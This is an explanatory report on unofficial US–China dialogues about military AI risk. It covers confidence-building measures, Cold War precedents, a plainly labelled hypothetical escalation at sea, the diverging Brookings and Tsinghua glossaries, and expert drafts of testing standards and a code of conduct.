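# Unofficial US–China talks on military AI: which risk-reduction measures are thought achievable

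## Unofficial diplomacy, confidence-building measures and military AI

Since 2019, former officials, retired officers and scholars from the United States and China have met privately to discuss how artificial intelligence (AI) in their armed forces could start or worsen a crisis, and what the two governments might do about it. Their proposals range from a shared glossary to testing standards and rules for encounters between uncrewed vehicles. The participants cannot commit their governments to anything. The governments have agreed on much less: a 2024 statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a channel, agreed in September 2026, for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

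### Talks that governments can disown

Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks. As the United States Institute of Peace defines the terms, Track I means official talks between governments, Track II brings together people outside government, and Track 1.5 mixes those outsiders with serving officials who attend in a private capacity. A US–China Track 1.5 dialogue held its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026. Chinese agencies and the Asia Society attended, and AI was on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

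Governments have not always liked unofficial diplomacy. In Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), Peter Jones, a Track II scholar at the University of Ottawa, quotes George Shultz, US secretary of state in the 1980s, who was "often somewhat leery of it" because he feared it would confuse other countries about Washington's position. More than once, Shultz had the State Department tell a foreign government that the United States was not involved in an unofficial initiative and did not endorse it.

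That denial is easy to issue, which is also a large part of why governments tolerate the talks. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over its results. They can take up an idea or walk away. Another reason, he said, is that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies, so they rely on outsiders who do. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a funder's analysis, calls this a "diplomatic subsidy". It also describes trial balloons, in which an official who is unsure how Beijing would react to a proposal asks a Track II participant to raise it. If the Chinese side reacts badly, no government has formally proposed anything.

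Unofficial talks matter only if their ideas reach people in office. One former senior US official told DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) that participants "debrief over a beer" with their old colleagues. The former official also assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect intelligence, and did not mind because reports sent through intelligence channels arrive faster. Participants on both sides brief their governments, and the Chinese participants generally have close ties to the party-state, so the distinction between Track II and Track 1.5 is unclear in practice. Jones describes an "Autonomy Dilemma" in which well-connected participants get a hearing but tend to think like the officials they used to be, while independent participants think more freely but nobody in government listens to them. American participants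 also have a legal reason to be careful, because the Logan Act of 1799 makes certain unauthorized negotiations with foreign governments a crime.

The best-documented case of what such talks can achieve comes from the Cold War, when scientists at the Pugwash conferences, an East–West forum, proposed using sealed seismic detectors to tell earthquakes from secret nuclear tests. Two senior American officials credited the idea with helping to ease a deadlock, although the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not end up using the detectors. Founders Pledge, which has advised on grants to several US–China dialogues and so has reason to favor them, concedes that self-promotion makes many such success stories hard to evaluate. One participant told DefenseScoop that, without Track II talks, AI would probably not have reached the agenda of the November 2023 summit between Presidents Biden and Xi. That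 is plausible, but it calls for the same caution because the participant has a stake in the claim.

### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Most of the proposals are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notification or a hotline, that make a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some way to check compliance. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the 2026 incident channel is not arms control. It restrains neither country's AI and has no enforcement or verification.

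*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, identifies several advantages of confidence-building measures. They involve fewer parties and put less national credibility at stake than treaties do, and states can start small and revise them as the technology changes. The proceedings add that states can also abandon them more easily, which is a real weakness if they do so during a crisis. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says that confidence-building measures cannot replace arms control treaties.

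Politicians have not always distinguished confidence-building measures from arms control. When American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a hotline in June 1963, Kennedy (1963) welcomed it as a step forward in "arms control and disarmament", though it limited no weapons. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) followed the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October, which had shown that heads of government needed to be able to contact each other quickly. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) describes teletype machines at either end of a 10,000-mile cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the line to keep Moscow from misreading the movements of the US fleet in the Mediterranean.

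The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated how American and Soviet forces behaved at sea without requiring either side to give up ships. In the late 1960s their ships had bumped one another, and ships and aircraft had made threatening movements at close range. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the agreement banned simulated attacks, required ships maneuvering close together to use accepted international signals, and had the two sides meet every year to review what had gone wrong. The yearly meetings continued even when relations were bad. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) recounts how, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of repeated violations around the landing ship *Harlan County* and considered postponing the 1980 meeting. A legal adviser objected that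 the meeting was where the Navy should seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s. That is an interested party's impression, but the navies kept using the agreement, which is some evidence that they found it useful.

### What militaries use AI for

AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the computer than the missile, and armed forces use it for very different tasks. The most routine are in logistics and office work. In intelligence analysis, software searches images and intercepted signals for things a human analyst should look at. Decision-support systems combine information from many sources and suggest what a commander might do, including what to strike.

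The American example is the Maven Smart System, built on software from the company Palantir. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, reports that a US Army corps used it to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. By September 2026, more than 100,000 US defense personnel were using it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, it helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites former officials who think that the software largely worked as programmed and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian and British forces also use AI in their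 targeting work.

With decision support, a person still gives the order, at least formally. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action, though Washington and Beijing define such systems differently. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes cases that public debate tends to lump together: a weapon that finishes its attack alone after losing contact with its operator, one that operates without human direction throughout an engagement, and a swarm that coordinates its own members. Many uncrewed vehicles carry no weapon and use autonomy only to navigate.

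AI is also used in cyber operations, where it can help attackers find and exploit software weaknesses and help defenders fix them. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, said in mid-2026 that AI-amplified cyber threats, including threats to critical infrastructure, were among the issues that most concerned the two governments.

### How a faulty system could start a fight

Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows because of accident, error or misreading, though neither side intends it to.

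Two navies, Blue and Green, patrol the same disputed reef. Blue has sent an uncrewed patrol boat whose software is allowed to fire on small craft that attack it. Blue's engineers trained the software mostly on pictures taken in clear weather. Blue's admirals cut the sea trials from six months to two after hearing that Green would soon field a similar boat.

One evening, in heavy rain, a Green coast guard ship lowers a motor launch to recover a drifting buoy. The launch speeds toward the patrol boat, whose software classifies it as a drone packed with explosives. The storm has broken the radio link, so no operator sees the mistake. The patrol boat opens fire and kills three sailors.

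On shore, Green's decision-support system combines the gunfire, the radio silence and two Blue aircraft on a routine flight, and rates a coordinated attack as the most likely explanation. The system has been right all year and the duty officer has only a few minutes, so the officer passes the assessment up. Green's commander orders a destroyer to point its fire-control radar at the nearest Blue frigate as a warning. Blue's software classifies the radar signal as the last step before a missile is fired, and the frigate's captain, who doesn't know about the motor launch, shoots first.

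Blue's government now announces, truthfully, that its patrol boat malfunctioned. Green asks for the software and the sensor logs. Blue refuses, because they would show Green how to defeat every other boat of that type. Green's leaders decide that the malfunction is a cover story and disperse their missile units, which Blue observes by satellite.

Participants in the unofficial talks have played a shorter version of this, set between "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", in which an algorithm's error killed a pilot. The players quickly saw that in a tense relationship neither side would believe the other's claim that it was an accident. The former US official who described the exercise to DefenseScoop called it an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had until then preferred to discuss broad principles.

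The faults in the invented case are ordinary. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, warned that fear of a rival could lead militaries to shorten testing, and that systems which do well in trials can fail badly when conditions change. Its claim that no AI system could grasp an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" is now dated, since current language models can at least make sense of one. Its point about commitment holds up better. A commander who sends an autonomous system into a crisis has fixed in advance how it will react to situations that nobody foresaw.

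Different measures would interrupt this sequence of events at different points. Longer trials to an agreed standard might have revealed the classifier's trouble with rain. Rules on how close small craft may come to an uncrewed boat might have kept the launch away. With a staffed line between the two headquarters, Blue could have explained what happened before the frigate fired, if Blue had known by then and Green had been willing to believe it.

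### Four questions in the word "feasible"

People who call a measure feasible may mean that it is technically possible to carry out and verify, that Beijing would accept it, that the US armed forces would accept it, or that the US agencies responsible for it could run it. A proposal can fail if it doesn't meet even one of these conditions.

AI compares worst with nuclear weapons on technical verification. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, find no equivalent for AI, because attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks do not yet produce evidence that experts on all sides would accept. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes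 that information that proves compliance may also reveal vulnerabilities, so Blue's refusal to hand over its logs was quite rational. But the difficulty varies a great deal between measures, from keeping ships at a distance, which a captain can check from the bridge, to testing software honestly, which nobody outside the laboratory can observe.

It is hard to judge from outside whether Beijing would accept such measures. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the dialogue, argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that confidence-building on AI requires efforts to get beyond the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look threatening to the other. A 2021 Chinese government position paper, quoted by Lonergan, lists strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks of military AI. Lonergan adds that Beijing also sees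 AI as a matter of the Communist Party's own security, a concern with no close American counterpart. The People's Liberation Army answers to the party's Central Military Commission, not the foreign ministry, so approval from a scholar, or even a diplomat, may be weak evidence of what the army will do.

For the US armed forces, the 1972 agreement is the encouraging precedent. Smith records in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs negotiated it in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. Both navies had the same complaint, and the remedy reduced neither navy's capability. A measure that slowed a targeting system with 100,000 users would be a very different request, and CNAS judged that militaries arguably rank safety below keeping up with their rivals.

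Risk-reduction measures also depend on administrative arrangements within each government. The annex to the 1963 hotline memorandum covers a year's spare parts, the exchange of teletype equipment and who pays for which stretch of cable, and it requires each government to name the agencies responsible for the line. An AI measure similarly needs an office to run it, staff on duty at night, and a common position among departments on what counts as an incident and what they may tell the Chinese about it. In Washington, that position comes out of the interagency process, normally run from the White House. The former officials in Track II talks know how this worked when they last did it, but they have to ask their old colleagues whether the offices are still staffed.

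## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its glossary

The unofficial dialogue with the fullest public record grew out of a July 2019 session on AI governance at Tsinghua University's World Peace Forum in Beijing. Afterwards the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, recalled the request in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants. Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, launched the project, and the teams first met in October 2019.

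Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, gave two reasons for it. Deep learning had produced startling successes, such as AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players, and people in both capitals had begun to talk of an arms race while their governments hardly discussed the subject with each other. Meserole also thought that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had emerged between two governments before others adopted them, and that norms for military AI might develop the same way.

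The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). That probably makes theirs the longest-running US–China dialogue devoted to AI in national security, though broader dialogues are older. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American nonprofit, held the fifteenth annual round of a general security dialogue in October 2025, and the separate series that met in Thailand in 2024 had taken up AI by about 2018.

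The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest have funded the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams meet in third countries, recently in Munich, Bali, Venice and Dubai, with 30 to 40 people or slightly more attending. Xiao and Zhu (2024) wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the teams continued to meet twice a year even when relations between the governments were at their lowest.

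### Memos, dinners and invented wars

The teams published nothing about the dialogue for its first few years. Meserole thought this helped make it work, as did the dinners and side conversations where people got to know one another before the talks moved online because of the pandemic.

Before the early rounds, each side also wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. A government that believes its rival is ignorant of these failures will expect the rival to rush unsafe systems into service, which gives it an excuse to do the same. A memo in which the rival's own experts describe the failures weakens that excuse. This reasoning holds only if the memo reaches the people who set testing schedules, and if they believe the experts who wrote it have some influence over the other side's army.

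Few cases of military AI going wrong were public, so the teams invented some. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, began with short hypotheticals and worked up to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. According to Xiao and Zhu, the cases included lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. Schneider wrote accidents that could have happened to either country, so that nobody had to defend their own country. The two sides took turns supplying the scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices showed which dangers worried it most.

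Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar from Shanghai who played in these games, remembered that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone insisted on keeping a human in the loop. Their restraint is weak evidence of what a duty officer would do, because the players were scholars and retired officials at a conference table, with no ships at sea and no superior demanding an answer. The games are better evidence of where the two sides disagreed or misread each other, which is how Schneider mostly described their use.

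One disagreement was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities across the board. In January 2025 the American participants took the prospect more seriously than most of their Chinese counterparts, and Lu doubted that the current technical path would lead to AGI at all. Schneider thought the argument over definitions mattered less than what each government came to believe, because a leader who thinks a machine has reached that level may let it make decisions about war. The Chinese team has since put more emphasis on AGI, and in June 2026 Lu, Xiao and colleagues called it an issue of "paramount strategic importance".

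Several other dialogues cover related topics. The participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are mostly senior scientists. Those who met in Venice in September 2024, including the computer scientists and Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called AI safety a "global public good". Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, makes Chinese experts' views available in English. CISS also runs a series with European experts, together with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organization. The four meetings in 2024 and 2025 dealt directly with military AI, and in one of the series' scenarios a decision-support system misidentified civilian vessels (CISS, *Summary and Key Outcomes*, 2026). A fifth meeting, in February 2026, addressed the misuse of AI by non-state actors (agenda in CISS 2026).

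### Two glossaries side by side

The participants found early on that they lacked common definitions, which kept them from understanding each other precisely. Xiao was encouraged that the five recognized nuclear powers had published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after what she described as ten years of difficult discussions. She reasoned that if those five could agree on a glossary for so sensitive a subject, China and the United States could try to write one for AI.

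A joint working group worked on the terms. In Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six, including autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction. They discussed 23 in Bali that June (CISS, 2024). Brookings (2024) published the American team's definitions on August 30, 2024. CISS published the Chinese team's definitions as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), which has 26 numbered entries.

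The teams proposed the next batch, 20 terms on risk, in Munich in February 2025, and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American definitions, which Brookings added on March 15, include some unusually exact thresholds. A catastrophic risk, for example, is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. They also cover the subject of these talks, an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". This can be a technical failure that sets off a chain reaction governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. It can also be a government's use of an AI system, on purpose or by accident, when neither side can confidently tell which moves will escalate the conflict or whether the other side's moves are deliberate.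 One more term, "loss of control", followed on January 20, 2026.

Both teams borrowed from official texts where they could. The Americans used the Defense Department's dictionary and directives but stated that none of their definitions was official. The Chinese used national technical standards, military reference works and a paper that Beijing had submitted to the United Nations. The two sets of definitions differ most on the terms that an agreement would depend on.

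**Autonomous weapons.** The American definition, from Defense Department Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if it needs no operator after activation, even if a human supervisor could override it. The Chinese entry has no such test. It explains what autonomy is for, warns that general prohibitions might undermine countries' legitimate defense, and proposes that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones.

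CISS lists five traits of an unacceptable weapon: it can kill, no human intervenes at any point in its mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns on its own in ways that exceed human prediction. Read literally, the list makes a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five traits.

In the invented clash at the reef, Blue's patrol boat fired on Green's motor launch. The boat is plainly an autonomous weapon system under the American definition. It is not unacceptable under the Chinese list, because it fires only at craft it classifies as attackers and there is no sign that it learns on patrol, but it is also hard to call acceptable, because acceptable weapons must allow human intervention at any time and the storm had cut the radio link. A treaty banning "unacceptable autonomous weapons" in Beijing's sense would probably leave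 the boat in service, and American officials who signed the treaty with their own definition in mind would have misunderstood what they agreed to.

Part of the trouble is terminology. Elsa Kania, writing for Brookings (2020), found that Chinese military writers discuss "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons", and that the PLA's official dictionary had an entry for "AI weapon" as early as 2011. They focus on how intelligent a weapon is, whereas the American definition depends on whether a person has to intervene. Xiao and Zhu named the distinction between autonomy and intelligence as the point on which the teams still differed.

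**Meaningful human control.** Neither government has adopted this phrase as a military term. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and CISS states that scholars invented the concept. The American team took its definition from two American scholars. Under that definition, operators must make informed and conscious decisions and know enough about the target, weapon and context to judge whether an attack is lawful, and designers, testers and trainers must have done their work properly. The Chinese team takes the phrase to mean that a human confirms at critical moments, such as when the system verifies a target and again before it strikes.

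On paper, the Chinese reading is the stricter one once a weapon is in flight. A missile that chose its own target after launch would fail it, because no human confirms the choice. It might pass the American test, if the officer who launched it knew enough about the area and the missile had performed well in trials. The American reading is the more demanding one before launch, since a human who approves each strike from an untested system satisfies the Chinese checkpoints and fails the American requirement for testing. (The Chinese team does ask for human judgment throughout design and use, but under a different entry, on trustworthy AI.)

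The Americans define loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese definition, in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also covers a system that fails to pursue the objectives humans intended. Targeting software that ranks the wrong buildings first, while its operators watch and could switch it off, would therefore be a loss of control under the Chinese definition but an ordinary malfunction to the Americans. The Chinese text also lists the danger that terrorists learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which most Americans would call misuse. If the two governments ever promised to notify each other of every loss of control, each would understand the promise to cover different incidents.

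Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry, suggested applying to AI systems two tests from international law that courts have used to judge a state's control of armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group if it funds, equips and helps plan for it, while "effective control" of a particular act requires direct orders. The analogy could help separate responsibility for fielding a system from responsibility for a single strike, but an armed group, unlike an AI system, can understand an order and refuse it.

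Participants in the separate Thailand series had the same difficulty. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Defense Department's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that Americans and Chinese had been "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons until both sides put their definitions in print. For instance, the Americans said "system" where the Chinese used a term that translated as "platform".

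### What the teams agreed on

In April 2024, four months before any of the glossary was published, Xiao and Zhu wrote that the terminology group's exchanges had "resulted in consensus on 25 terms". Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense who leads the US delegation, and Ryan Hass gave a different account for Brookings that month. They wrote that the teams had deliberately avoided lowest-common-denominator shared definitions and had compared the definitions their governments' agencies already used.

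The published texts support the American account, since the two sides define several of the most important terms differently. The number 25 matches neither the 23 terms that the teams discussed in June nor the 26 entries that CISS printed in August. Most likely, the teams agreed on a list of terms worth defining, and Xiao and Zhu called this consensus. CISS later wrote more plainly that each side provided its "respective definitions" for the 2025 batch.

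Some accounts nevertheless describe the glossary as agreed by both sides. In January 2025, Forrest spoke of a "common glossary" and credited it with the presidents' statement on nuclear weapons two months earlier. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported Kahl as describing a "shared glossary", though in the transcript Kahl says only that the teams worked together to build one. In *Preventing Blind Trust* (October 2025), Jeong and Yeo more accurately wrote that no mutually agreed glossary existed, but they were wrong to add that the American side had no entry for meaningful human control.

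Parallel glossaries may be more useful than a merged one to an official drafting an agreement, although a merged one would have been a greater diplomatic achievement. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, described its purpose as mapping where the two sides' perceptions of risk diverge. An official who reads the two entries on loss of control can see that any joint text needs its own definition of the phrase. A single definition vague enough for both teams to sign would have hidden that need.

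### Routes into government

The dialogue's ideas reach government most directly when officials attend. Xiao and Zhu report that the two think tanks invited official observers, submitted summary reports to government departments and told them how the project was progressing. An observer hears arguments that a summary leaves out, and learns who objected and how strongly. The summaries are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the two governments received the same account.

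American participants also see their former colleagues, both socially and professionally. Before the 2024 meeting in Thailand, the US team in that series met Defense Department officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and planned to meet them again afterwards. Meeting first gives officials a chance to object to an idea before the Chinese participants hear it.

Members of both delegations, including Xiao, have published some of their ideas in a joint paper with proposals for encounters between AI-enabled forces. In June 2026 Xiao drew on official Chinese documents to present China's understanding of the main military-AI terms at UN consultations in Geneva, and China's disarmament ambassador briefed the CISS delegation on Beijing's positions (CISS 2026). On the Chinese side, ideas therefore pass from scholars to officials and from officials to scholars, so a foreign listener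 may be hearing government policy from a scholar who heard it from an ambassador.

Participants can also carry ideas into office. Each new American administration fills many posts with people from think tanks, so somebody who spent years on these scenarios could later be responsible for a real one. So far, though, the best-known Americans in this dialogue, Kahl, Hass and Edelman, have taken part after leaving government.

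### Did Track II put AI on the 2023 summit agenda?

All of these routes could exist without any idea changing a decision. The boldest claim that an idea did change one concerns the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023, and comes from an anonymous participant in the Thailand series who spoke to DefenseScoop. The participant argued that AI is so complicated that somebody had to "set the table" and make officials on both sides comfortable enough to recommend it to their leaders.

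Others have made weaker versions of the claim. According to a 2024 commentary on China-US Focus, a website based in Hong Kong, Track II talks had laid "an important foundation" for the official dialogue. Kahl and Hass wrote that their teams had worked discreetly in part to help the governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly, but did not claim that this had worked. These judgments come mostly from people who run such dialogues or take part in them. They could still be true, and participants may be the only people outside government who know what they told whom. But the person who made the strongest claim gave no name and cited no document or official.

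AI's prominence could also explain why Biden and Xi discussed it. ChatGPT had appeared a year before their summit, and by 2023 governments could not easily ignore AI. Two weeks before the two leaders met, both countries had signed a declaration on AI risks at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. Officials who had just negotiated that text hardly needed retired generals to persuade them that their leaders should discuss AI.

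The official talks that followed in Geneva in May 2024 also count against the claim. If Track II had prepared the two governments, both delegations should have known what they had come to discuss. Hass called the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the delegations had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The preparation may have reached the people who planned the summit but not those who went to Geneva, but that would make it much less impressive.

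A White House or Chinese foreign ministry memo from the autumn of 2023 that cited a Track II report would be better evidence for the claim, as would a named official's statement that a debriefing had changed a recommendation. Records showing that the item grew out of the Bletchley negotiations, or that officials had settled on it before anyone briefed them, would be strong evidence against it. A match between a proposal and an outcome is only weak evidence of influence. For example, on September 24, 2026, just after Xi arrived in the United States, China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) quoted Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow and dialogue participant, calling for the governments to decide which AI incidents require notification and which departments should handle them. The governments agreed on an incident channel during the same visit, but officials had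 presumably been working on it well before the article appeared.

On present evidence, some officials probably found it easier to recommend AI as a summit topic because people they trusted had already discussed it with the Chinese for four years without mishap. It is a guess that AI would have been missing from the summit without those talks.

### Who attends, and who is listening

The dialogue tends to attract people who think US–China talks are worthwhile, since few others would give up several weeks a year to attend. Xiao attributed its survival partly to both teams' belief in the importance of talking. An outsider can therefore learn less from the participants' agreement than from agreement among randomly chosen officers.

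Hass, who has heard this skepticism both in government and since leaving it, raised it with Edelman in July 2026. Edelman replied that Track II explores ideas, not policies, and that the talks rest on mutual interest because the governments do not trust each other on these issues. "No one wants to have a conversation for its own sake," Edelman told Brookings. Hass added that progress is "very jagged": some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then there is a sudden step forward. Speaking about the Thailand series, Shanahan said he "understands completely" why people are pessimistic. He admitted to being cynical at times and said he walks into every meeting with his "eyes wide open".

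These are reasonable defenses of the talks, but they don't remove the bias in who attends. If Hass is right that progress comes in jumps, failure is also harder to recognize, because a dialogue between jumps looks the same as one that has stopped.

A second worry concerns the Chinese participants' independence. The working group that wrote the Chinese glossary included two serving professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. CISS says it does research for the foreign ministry and other ministries. One speaker in Bali came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which Western analysts link to the Ministry of State Security. The American side has government ties too. A researcher from the US National Defense University, which belongs to the Defense Department, moderated a session at the Bali meeting. But the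 Americans can cite, and criticize, published policy on military AI. Schneider noted in January 2025 that the dialogue still lacked comparable public documents from the Chinese side.

Closeness to the state is less of a problem if the purpose is to get a message through. Kyle Chan of Brookings made a related point about the official talks, saying in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that a "green light from the top in China" matters even if the talks begin small. But Americans who rely on well-connected messengers may mistake a rehearsed official position for a private opinion.

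The same connections raise the risk of espionage. Chinese intelligence may well be listening, as the former US official in the Thailand series accepted, but the Americans learn things too. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former officials' view that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were speaking of official talks, but the point applies to unofficial ones. How much a participant can give away depends on the task. The American glossary cites public documents, so a spy would learn nothing from it that isn't already public. A frank memo on how AI systems fail is riskier to share, especially if the writer recently helped to buy them.

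In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) made the best-supported criticism, which was that most participants in Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, and few were scientists or people from the industry. Sun had seen this himself as a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. He and Xu feared that such a group would dwell on geopolitics and neglect technical problems that engineers might be able to solve.

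The organizers have since partly addressed this. At the Munich round of February 2025, Tucker Hamilton, formerly the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, co-chaired the session on terminology, and Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic chaired another on grading risks, according to CISS's report on the meeting (2025). Hamilton has the kind of experience Xu and Sun were asking for. Sellitto, though, worked on geopolitics and security policy, so he added a company's perspective more than engineering expertise. When the Bali meeting discussed the prospects of AI companies in the two countries, Sellitto spoke for the American industry and Lu, an academic, gave the other keynote. A session on how targeting software fails would benefit from participants on both sides who have built such software.

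### Modest hopes for military AI

The participants have often been more cautious about their own prospects than their critics might expect. In April 2024, a few weeks before the first official talks, Xiao and Zhu judged that AI governance in general would get onto the official agenda more readily than military AI. They thought official communication specifically on military AI was unlikely, given the American election and the uncertainty about Washington's China policy, and concluded that Track II should keep discussing the subject in the meantime. Kahl and Hass, writing the same month, urged the two governments to discuss military applications directly, including how to avoid unintended escalation. The two sides of the dialogue had taken part in the same meetings but gave different advice on what officials should take up first.

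The dialogue's agenda has since shifted toward dangers that threaten both countries from outside. Its early rounds dealt mainly with how AI-enabled weapons identify targets and whether they comply with international law. In Venice in October 2024, participants discussed catastrophic risks from advanced AI and disinformation (CISS (2024)). The Dubai round a year later still included AI and nuclear weapons, but participants spent most of their time on grading risks, loss of control and non-state actors (CISS (2025)). In Munich in February 2026, the main topics included terrorists' possible misuse of AI (CISS (2026)).

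The change makes sense because AI itself has changed and neither government wants a terrorist group to acquire a biological weapon. The two governments can also agree more easily about terrorists than about each other's navies. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun advised the governments to build on principles they already share on military matters, "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". He saw much more room for cooperation on civilian risks.

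## A draft code of conduct and testing standards for military AI

Another group of American and Chinese experts had already spent years discussing the military details that Sun thought governments should not rush into. Their talks produced a draft code of conduct for AI-enabled military systems and, in December 2024, a white paper on how armed forces should test them.

### Who convened the experts

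The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a Swiss mediation organization that also runs the China–Europe series with CISS, convened the group that drafted the code. HD's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* describes two years of consultations, in person and online, among academics and former officials from the United States, China, Europe and Latin America. The participants had backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, law and weapons design.

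The white paper also took nearly two years. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed it, and Russians had attended earlier meetings, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary of the paper. The participants included people with backgrounds in computer science and business, which partly answers Xu and Sun's complaint that such talks had too few technical people. INHR probably convened the meetings, although CNAS does not name a convenor. CNAS refers readers to INHR for the full text, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls INHR an "expert-convening policy nonprofit". Its founding president, Eric Richardson, is a lawyer and former US diplomat who leads its mediation work on AI, according to a staff biography, ICAS's *Eric Richardson*.

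DefenseScoop did not name the organizer of the May 2024 meeting in Thailand either, but that meeting very probably belonged to the same series as the white paper. The Americans went there seven months before the white paper appeared, hoping to finalize a set of testing standards. One of them described a part of those standards, on investigating accidents, that closely matches one of the white paper's recommendations. The dates also fit, since the American participants had joined the talks in 2018 or later and INHR traces its dialogue to 2018 in *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), a notice for an event at the UN.

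The connection to HD's code is looser. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that when he joined, around 2020, the group was working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and that it later moved on to testing. HD's draft is the most likely candidate for that code. If so, the same talks either moved from one host to another or had two hosts.

### What the code was for

HD wanted to find out whether experts from the countries furthest ahead in military AI could agree on principles and limits for weapons and related systems with significant AI components. Some of them had attended the UN's talks on lethal autonomous weapons, where delegates defend their governments' public positions, and HD hoped they would be more flexible in private. It also thought that limiting such systems would become impractical once armed forces used them everywhere.

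That deadline may have passed for targeting software such as Maven. Armed forces would still give up less by accepting limits on rarer systems, such as weapons that keep learning after they enter service.

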